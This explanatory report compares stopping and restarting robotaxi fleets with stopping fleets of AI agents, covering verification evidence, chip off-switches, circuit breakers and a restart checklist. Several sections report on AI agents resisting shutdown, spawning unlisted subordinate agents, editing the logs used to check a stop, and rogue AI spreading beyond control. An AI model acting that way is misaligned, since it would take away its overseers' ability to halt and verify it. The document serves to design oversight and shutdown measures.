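After an official orders a fleet to stop, someone has to check that every unit has stopped, because some can keep running even after the company receives the order. Someone also has to check that the fault that made the stop necessary is gone before the units restart, because it may remain even when the whole fleet has stopped.

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. The city's records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars, with the largest number between 6 and 8 p.m. At 6 p.m., a company in that position could truthfully confirm that it had suspended service even though its cars were still blocking streets.

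### What outsiders can see

| Check | What outsiders can see | What only the operator's records show |
|---|---|---|
| The company received the order | Any reply it sends | When the order arrived and when instructions went out to the cars |
| Every car obeyed | Cars on the street, and whether the app still offers rides | Each car's location and status, and which cars are out of contact |
| The cause is fixed | Whether the same failure happens again | Software versions, requests for help and how long they waited |

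Seeing one car pick up a passenger is enough to prove that the fleet hasn't fully stopped, but nobody can confirm a full stop by watching an empty street, because a car may be running somewhere else. A moving car may also be allowed, since a company that has lost its driverless permits can usually still test with a person at the wheel. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an indicator inside the cabin that shows when the automated system is on, but a passerby can't easily see it.

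The operator's records can also have gaps. When Cruise lost contact with its fleet for 20 minutes in May 2022, its staff could not have confirmed that a stop order had worked. An operator should therefore count any unit it can't reach as running until someone finds it. Comparing the operator's records with the city's also helps. After the blackout, San Francisco had records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars, while Waymo knew of two.

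Since July 1, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. These notices could help the DMV see whether a fault has returned after a restart.

### The dispute over Waymo's stoppage data

On January 9, 2026, Robert Mason, a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission, asked Waymo how many cars had stopped in the blackout. Jack Stoddard, a lawyer for Waymo, declined to say. According to the transcript of the commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Stoddard argued that the number is a trade secret because someone could combine it with a map of the dark traffic lights and learn how Waymo uses its fleet.

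Mason asked whether a number alone, such as 75 cars, would be confidential, and Stoddard said it would. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that some people in the audience chuckled. Mason pointed out that the CPUC had not yet ruled on Waymo's trade secret claims. Waymo had already given preliminary information to CPUC staff and the DMV in confidence, so the dispute was mainly about what the public could know.

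San Francisco didn't respond to the trade secret argument. Its lawyer, Misha Tsukerman, said the city was still gathering information about the effects on first responders and would be happy to take part in a hearing on the evidence. The objections came from drivers' groups. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance said the public's need to know what happens in an emergency overrides any claim to confidentiality. Cindy Reyes, who spoke for several union locals and a gig workers' union, said the trade secret argument was still delaying the release of data about ride-hailing companies. Both spoke for drivers who compete with robotaxis, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

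On January 30 Waymo released the total, 1,593 stops. It called the release voluntary and said it was not giving up its claim over the stoppage data in its quarterly reports or anywhere else.

The release weakens the case for keeping such totals secret. In the same filing, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area, which reveals more about how it uses its fleet than the number of stops does. Waymo has a better case for keeping the detailed data secret, because a rival might be able to work out where Waymo's cars operate most from the time and place of every stop over several months. The CPUC could publish totals and waiting times but withhold exact locations. Waymo told the commission that an industry-wide list of confidential data was unnecessary, and that any such list should apply only to future reports.

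### What California's new reports leave out

The DMV's 2026 rules add reporting requirements for immobilized vehicles and system failures. They don't change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes, so Waymo must still report its stoppage events to the CPUC.

Companies report immobilizations monthly for driverless testing and quarterly for commercial service. The first quarterly reports should cover July to September 2026. For each immobilization, companies report how long the car was stopped, who moved it, and what they tried before someone had to drive it or take it away. They also report whether the car was on rail tracks and whether another of their cars was stuck within 50 meters. That last answer should show how often cars block a street as a group.

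But the definition in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive. At most 63 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout could have counted, because the rest ended with the car driving on by itself. A car that blocked an intersection for 50 minutes while it waited for a remote assistant would not have counted. The form doesn't quite match this definition, because it lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way to clear a car.

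A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the automated system from driving reliably. Reports of system failures replace the California DMV's reports on "disengagements", which covered every time the automated system was off, whether after a routine or precautionary intervention or after a real failure. The DMV concluded that the disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

The new failure report includes a cause, such as a software problem or lost communication. But it applies when a person in the driver's seat takes over, so a robotaxi company would have little to report about cars with nobody in that seat. The immobilization report covers those cars but doesn't include the reason they stopped. If something like the Wuhan outage happened in California, the DMV would learn from the reports how many cars people had to move and how long each had stood there, but not the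 cause.

Neither report includes the software version. The DMV can request it separately, along with the cause and the company's remedy. The company must make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time. The DMV can demand a faster answer if it suspects an imminent hazard, and it can suspend a company that doesn't respond. However, officials have to know that something happened before they can ask about it.

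Waymo asked the CPUC to let companies with at least three years of driverless service file data once a year instead of every quarter. It also opposed a requirement to report how long passengers wait for customer support, calling the requirement premature.

### Who may approve a restart

The DMV lifts a suspension or restriction once the company has explained to the department's satisfaction how it has dealt with the problem. Waymo would have to do this to get its driverless cars back on California's freeways.

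The rules don't require an independent test of the fix. Under what appears to be the earlier wording, the DMV had to verify that the manufacturer had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". Now it must verify that the manufacturer has described how it addressed them. This may change little for commercial permits, because the DMV must still be satisfied before it lifts the order. For testing permits, though, the rule mentions only the manufacturer's description.

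A convincing description can be wrong. The Austin school district, for example, reported more violations after Waymo's school bus update.

When the DMV suspends a company's permit, the company also automatically loses the CPUC's permission to carry passengers. It is less clear who restores that permission. A 2018 decision requires the commission to determine that the company can safely resume. A 2020 decision only bars the company from getting its permission back before the DMV acts. In January 2026, the CPUC asked companies and other interested parties whether its staff should be able to decide.

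Waymo argued that staff should be able to reinstate permits for the pilot programs and for commercial service with a safety driver, because staff already issue them. It wanted staff to handle fully driverless service as well, unless unusual circumstances called for a decision by the commissioners.

According to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), seven local agencies and labor groups generally wanted the commission itself, not its staff, to decide whether to reinstate suspended permits. San Francisco's transportation agency and airport would have let staff reinstate only pilot permits with a safety driver, and only if the suspension was unrelated to safety or to misleading customers or the commission. The union locals wanted state and local agencies to approve a restart too. Zoox suggested that staff handle isolated incidents in commercial service and the commissioners handle systemic problems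 that put passengers at unreasonable risk.

Matthew Baker, the commissioner assigned to the case, largely sided with Waymo in a proposed decision on September 4. Under his proposal, once the DMV reinstated a company's permit, the company would give CPUC staff evidence that it had resolved the problem, and staff could then restore its permission. Staff could refer a case to the commissioners if it raised a new policy question or an unresolved dispute about the facts, but they wouldn't have to. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission approves it, and the earliest it could vote was October 8.

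If staff decide, a company that has already satisfied the DMV, which has the main responsibility for road safety, doesn't have to wait for a commission meeting. But Cruise lost its permits partly because the DMV said the company had misrepresented safety information. Under Baker's proposal, staff could restore a company's permission after a case like that without a public vote. Requiring a vote whenever a company had misled a regulator would cover the most worrying cases and leave routine ones to staff.

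### Restarting without anyone's permission

Waymo had stopped voluntarily, so it could restart when it chose, and it returned to service the day after the blackout. Its filing mentions no outside approval for the restart, and apparently no agency had suspended its permit.

Waymo restarted its fleet because the power was back, before it had finished fixing the weakness that the blackout exposed. On January 9, 19 days later, Stoddard said Waymo was still updating its software to rely less on remote assistants at dark traffic lights. Another large outage in that time could have caused much the same traffic jam.

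The decision was defensible, because the cars could handle ordinary traffic and large blackouts are rare. A sensible interim rule would have been to suspend service as soon as traffic lights went dark across a large area. Waymo may have had such a rule, but nobody outside the company was required to check whether it did.

### Proving that AI agents have stopped

Nobody can tell by sight whether an AI agent is still running. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company confirm to DHS that it had carried out an order, but the department would need other evidence to check that. The table below lists four possible sources of that evidence. Telemetry means measurements that servers automatically send to a monitoring system, such as how many requests they are handling.

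| Evidence | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Server telemetry | The model has stopped producing output on those servers | Agents that use another company's model, and servers that don't report |
| Usage records from model and tool providers | Which accounts were active after the stop | Downloaded models, and programs that no longer call a model or a recorded tool |
| Revoked credentials | Agents can't use those keys to log in again | Keys nobody listed, and temporary passes that remain valid |
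| On-site inspection | Particular machines are off or idle | Machines elsewhere, and work that the company moved before the visit |

A telemetry reading of zero can mean that the agents have stopped or that the monitoring has failed. Staff can confirm that a revoked key no longer works by trying to use it, which is better evidence than a note that it was revoked. Usage records are especially valuable when another company keeps them, because an operator can't alter its bank's list of payments or overlook an account that its model supplier has billed.

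Inspectors can visit a data center, but they would probably check only some of the machines. If 10 of 1,000 servers were still running the agents, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all 10. Even if they found a busy server, they might need the operator's help to learn what it was doing.

Comparing two records can reveal agents that neither would show alone. Suppose an operator has 10,000 agents on its list and confirms that 9,940 have stopped. The other 60 don't respond. Each agent normally sends the model two requests a minute, and the model supplier still sees 180 requests a minute from the operator's account:

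180 ÷ 2 = 90 agents still running

At most 60 of these can be the silent agents on the list, so at least 30 others must be running without the operator's knowledge. The operator's own agents may have started them as subordinate agents.

The check also has to last long enough to catch delayed actions. If an agent scheduled a payment for next Monday, the records could show no activity all weekend. Staff should search for scheduled jobs directly and keep watching for longer than the longest delay the agents could have set.

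### A proposed restart checklist

The following checklist is a proposal for restarting an agent fleet after a serious fault. It is based on problems that robotaxi companies have had, and no regulator has adopted it.

1. Account for every agent, and treat any that staff can't reach as still running. Cruise's 20-minute loss of contact is the reason for this step.
2. State the cause and the evidence for it. Cruise changed its explanation of the North Beach stall within a week. If the cause is still unknown, restart only with limits that would contain a repeat.
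3. Recreate the conditions that triggered the fault and test the fix in them, with as many agents as the real fleet has. Waymo's checks at dark traffic lights had worked in smaller outages.
4. Review unfinished work before the agents resume it. Otherwise they may repeat a payment that an employee has already made by hand.
5. Restart a small group first, and write down in advance what result would stop the fleet again. The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving in November after earlier corrective measures had failed to prevent more incidents.
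6. Get approval from someone who doesn't lose money while the fleet is idle. If an official ordered the stop, that official's agency should approve the restart.
7. Tell the people affected how many agents were involved, how long the fault lasted and what has changed. Waymo took almost six weeks to release its total for the blackout.

An operator that pauses its fleet for ten minutes over a false alarm can skip most of these steps. It should still account for every agent, because if any agent kept working through the pause, the stop control is faulty.

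## Testing which robotaxi lessons hold for AI agents

The reasons for the restart checklist come from robotaxi incidents. AI agents differ from robotaxis in several ways, most of which make agents harder to stop.

### No location that anyone can point to

Unlike a robotaxi, an AI agent is not a physical object that a police officer can point at. A large AI system may also run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. On this view, a rule like California's geofencing requirement offers few lessons for AI agents because it depends on a map.

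An operator can find an agent remotely by its account or key, even without a street address, while a car stuck in an intersection may need a tow truck. The missing location is mainly a problem for local stops by outsiders, who don't have the operator's list of accounts and keys. It also makes partial stops harder to define. It matters much less for a fleet-wide stop, which covers every unit wherever it is.

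The computers that run the agents do have a physical location. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), staff could unplug particular servers instead of cutting off a whole data center, and cameras or inspectors could confirm that they had. But even one server may be handling requests from many companies' agents.

### Agents that start other agents

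Unlike a robotaxi, an agent can create another of its kind in seconds, perhaps on another company's machine, and the new agent can do the same. If each agent starts another every ten minutes, one agent becomes 64 in an hour and 4,096 in two. The operator's list of running agents would be out of date before staff finished working through it. This is mainly a problem for fleet-wide stops, though a partial stop can also miss new agents that carry a different label.

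An operator can cap the number of agents only on machines it controls. It could also copy the way a robotaxi handles a lost connection, which is to stop without waiting for an order. Each agent would get a pass to the operator's accounts that expires after 15 minutes, and the operator would renew passes only for agents on its list. An agent that staff didn't know about would lose access within 15 minutes without anyone having to find it. TechTarget, a business technology publication, similarly recommends that agents switch to a locked or limited mode if they lose contact with the system that controls them.

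This design has the weakness that stranded Cruise's cars in June 2022, when they lost contact with a company server. If the renewal service fails, every agent loses its access within 15 minutes, including those working properly.

When agents run on rented machines, the machines' owner can help shut them down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through computing hardware and finds that cloud providers can already suspend customers' accounts. But a customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and no provider can cut off a machine the customer owns.

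### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to run. This is as if Waymo gave away its driving software for people to install in their own cars. Waymo could publish a correction, but it couldn't force owners to install it or to take their cars off the road.

The most serious objection to using robotaxis as a model for fleet-wide stops of AI agents is that there may be no operator to carry one out. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that once powerful models spread widely, controlling them could become impossible. They see no technological obstacle to limiting the release of model weights, but they give their lowest readiness rating to monitoring consumer computers.

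A downloaded model still needs a computer, and usually accounts and websites to do anything useful, so cloud providers and website owners can impose partial stops. Local stops still work because users can end their own agents. Even together, these measures can't stop a whole fleet, and some researchers are looking to the chips for a way to do that.

### Off-switches in computer chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need valid authorization to run, Axios reported. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some operation that the chip can't do without. Authorization would work like this:

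1. A security block generates a new random number, which the chip's owner will probably pass on to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
2. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

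The authorizer shuts the chips down by no longer issuing licenses. Petrie prefers this to an "off" signal because no signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar licensing scheme as a "controllable pause button" that governments could use on hardware already in service, if manufacturers had built the feature in.

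The pause would be slow. Suppose each license covers one day's work at full speed, and the chips renew theirs at different times of day. Twelve hours after the authorizer stops issuing licenses, half the chips would still be running. Shorter licenses would stop the chips sooner, but Petrie suggests making them last long enough, perhaps days, for engineers to repair a broken connection. Otherwise a network failure could shut down chips that were being used legitimately.

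A security block also can't distinguish faulty agents from useful ones, so withholding licenses would stop everything on the chip, which could include many companies' work. This makes the method poorly suited to partial stops.

Ansari considers hardware off-switches plausible but in need of research, and cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Barnett and colleagues also put hardware controls in their lowest category, for ideas without working prototypes. Even if the chips were ready, many governments would not accept hardware that another country could disable.

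Congress is considering a smaller step, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. The methods could include inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

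The act is one of three chip measures that Congress may add to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip restrictions that committee members want in the bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Knowing where a chip is doesn't stop it from running. Reuters reported that Foster had earlier planned a bill that would also keep unlicensed chips from starting up. But CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches and excludes consumer hardware, so it would not cover a downloaded model running on a gaming computer. That gap could grow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that better algorithms may reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI, which would leave governments with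 more machines to watch.

### Actions faster than human review

California gives a robotaxi company 30 seconds to answer an official's call. An AI agent may have done its damage by then, so rules about human response times seem outdated.

But robotaxis make their most urgent decisions, such as braking for a pedestrian, without waiting for human approval. An agent's operator can automate its most urgent stops too. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes "circuit breakers" that halt activity automatically under preset conditions. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. Axios reports that OpenAI is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

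Suppose a faulty agent issues a $40 refund every two seconds, or $72,000 an hour. If an employee needs 30 minutes to confirm the fault, the company loses $36,000. If the payment system instead blocks any agent that refunds $2,000 within an hour, the agent stops after 50 refunds, or 100 seconds.

A circuit breaker catches only what its designers thought to measure. A spending limit would not have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because sending the form cost nothing. People still need to handle faults like that, and any fault that goes on for hours.

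Speed matters most for a local stop, where the user may not find the button in time. A partial or fleet-wide stop is still useful when the decision is slow, because it prevents what the other agents would have done next.

### No permit to suspend

AI agent operators have no permit that officials could revoke, so officials who wanted to stop a fleet, like the Austin school district, could only ask the operator to stop it.

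Operators can face pressure from their suppliers as well as from permits. Most agents depend on a model supplier, a cloud provider or a bank, and any of these can suspend an operator's account if the contract allows it. But a supplier loses revenue when it cuts off a large customer, and it may not offer the customer a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials their own power, but mainly over large developers.

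The lack of a permit for AI agents affects stops that officials order, whether partial or fleet-wide, but not a user's stop button or an operator's decision to suspend its own agents. It also removes a reason to prepare for emergencies. A robotaxi company must describe its emergency procedures before it gets a deployment permit. Without that requirement, an agent operator may not discover that it lacks such procedures until an emergency occurs.

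### An agent that might resist

An AI agent might try to avoid being stopped, which could undermine all three kinds of stop. Gruetzemacher cites recent research in which AI systems resisted shutdown. The robotaxi record contains no such resistance. A robotaxi that drives into a closed area has misread the scene or missed a message.

Part of the robotaxi record may still apply to AI agents, but only when people lose control of them by accident. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for anyone to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately works against people. Circuit breakers suit accidental cases because the trouble ends once they break the connections that sustain it. Against an adversarial system, responders need measures they can escalate, and they shouldn't lift them until they have removed the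 threat.

Staff may not know which kind they are facing. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that loss of control can be fully observed only after it happens, and that researchers haven't settled which combinations of warning signs show it is approaching.

Whatever the cause, it helps to keep the stop controls out of the agent's reach. TechTarget advises running a kill switch outside the model's reasoning, so that the agent can't override or disable it. TechTarget also claims that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so, which is too strong as a general claim but a sensible assumption for a designer. Logs used to check a stop need the same protection, since a log that the agent can edit is poor evidence that it has stopped.

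### Advantages of stopping software

In other ways agents are easier to stop than cars, because a paused fleet of agents doesn't block roads. Their operator can save the state of each task and resume it later, and can log every action for staff to examine. According to TechTarget, software can sometimes roll back an agent's changes to files or a database. These advantages make partial and fleet-wide stops less disruptive, so an operator can pause agents on weaker evidence than a robotaxi company would need.

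Much of this disappears when people depend on the agents. Suppose a pharmacy chain's agents check 3,000 prescription refills an hour and can check at most 4,000. A two-hour pause leaves 6,000 refills waiting. After the restart, the agents can clear only 1,000 of these an hour while keeping up with new ones, so the backlog takes six hours to clear. Stopped agents don't block streets as robotaxis can, but a patient who needs insulin that evening may not get it.

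Saved tasks go out of date as well. If a doctor changes a dose during the pause, an agent that resumes from its saved record may approve the old dose. The agents would have to check the current prescriptions before continuing. Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip.

Dependence can also make people unwilling to order a stop. Gruetzemacher counts this as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so long that they can't collectively decide to switch it off. Backups help because officials are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know its effects will be manageable.

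Backups can also weaken a stop. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* advises companies to prepare for a government shutdown of their AI supplier, and one option it mentions is switching to an open-source model on their own servers. Switching would keep the pharmacy open, but if the fault were in the pharmacy's own instructions to its agents, the original supplier could no longer stop the agents.

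### Catastrophic harm

Robotaxi stops have mostly caused congestion and delay. Some held up ambulances and fire crews, which could lead to deaths, but the city could still wait for tow trucks and reopen its streets the next day. People who had to stop an AI system that was causing catastrophic harm might not have that much time.

Gruetzemacher sorts responses to accidental loss of control into three classes by severity. The mildest uses automated kill switches and human checkpoints. The second adds emergency shutdowns by regulators and the splitting up of national computer networks, and the most severe involves shutdowns across several countries. Robotaxi companies have experience with automatic stops and regulators' orders, but an order to one taxi company is a much smaller intervention than splitting up a country's networks.

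Officials might not know whose system to stop. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to work out who was responsible. San Francisco never had this problem with Waymo because the company's name is on its cars.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures the United States could in theory take against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, or releasing specialized AI programs to find and destroy it. Vermeer concluded that none was likely to be reliable. In one rough example, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations,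 which other nuclear powers might mistake for an attack.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to a system that has already spread. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centers, so it doesn't show that an early stop would fail. It suggests that officials should act before a system spreads, even if the evidence is uncertain.

Waymo let most passengers finish their trips during the blackout, but in a catastrophe staff shouldn't let an agent finish a step that could kill people.

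### An airline's customer service agents

The robotaxi lessons are most useful when one company runs the agents on hosted models. Suppose an airline has 2,000 customer service agents that each handle six conversations an hour. After a faulty update, the agents cancel the return flight whenever a passenger changes the outbound one. If one conversation in 20 involves such a change, the agents cancel 600 return flights an hour.

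A passenger who notices a problem can ask for a human, and an employee can pause that conversation, but this local stop helps only one passenger. The airline needs to recognize that the complaints are related, much as a robotaxi company needs to treat several stalled cars on one street as a group.

A fleet-wide stop would end the cancellations, but it would also send 12,000 conversations an hour to the airline's human staff. If 150 employees can each handle five an hour, they can take 750, or about 6%. Withdrawing only the cancellation tool is better, because the agents can keep answering questions about baggage and delays. The airline can do this in minutes if it knows which tool is at fault and has given that tool its own key. If it doesn't know, it may have to suspend everything and let customers wait.

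If the airline refuses to act, its model supplier can cut off the account. That would stop the agents' conversations but would not restore any canceled seats, so the airline's staff would still have to do that.

### Thousands of users with a downloaded model

Suppose 8,000 people run agents built on the same downloaded model, using the same free program to connect it to the web. An error in the program makes the agents request pages from a county records site repeatedly until the site fails, and the county has no single operator to call.

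The county can block the agents it recognizes. The program's publisher can post a warning and a corrected version, much like a vehicle recall in which each owner has to arrange the repair. Cloud providers can suspend customers who rent machines from them.

Suppose 4,800 of the users rent their machines and 3,200 own them. If the providers suspended every renter, and half of the owners saw the warning and stopped, 1,600 agents, a fifth of the total, would still be running. The number would probably be higher in practice. Ansari notes that cloud providers' records cover details such as the type of chip and the hours used. These don't normally show which model a customer is running, so the providers would miss some of the agents or suspend customers who had nothing to do with them.

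| Robotaxi lesson | Airline's hosted agents | Downloaded model with 8,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Staff a line to someone who can stop any unit | Holds | Fails, because nobody controls all the agents |
| Keep units out of one area | Holds, with a tool in place of an area | Holds in part, where website owners can recognize the agents |
| Decide in advance when to suspend the fleet | Holds | Each user would have to decide separately |
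| Try an update on a few units first | Holds | The publisher can do it, but can't control who installs the update |
| Account for every unit before restarting | Holds | Fails, because nobody has a full list |
| Build in a safe stop that needs no outside command | Holds | Holds if the publisher includes it before release |

The built-in stop is the most useful of these for downloaded models because it doesn't require anyone to find the users. The publisher could have set the program to pause after 100 identical requests and ask the user whether to continue. Most of the 8,000 agents would then have stopped within minutes. Users could remove the limit, so it would protect the county from mistakes but not from people who wanted to take down its site.
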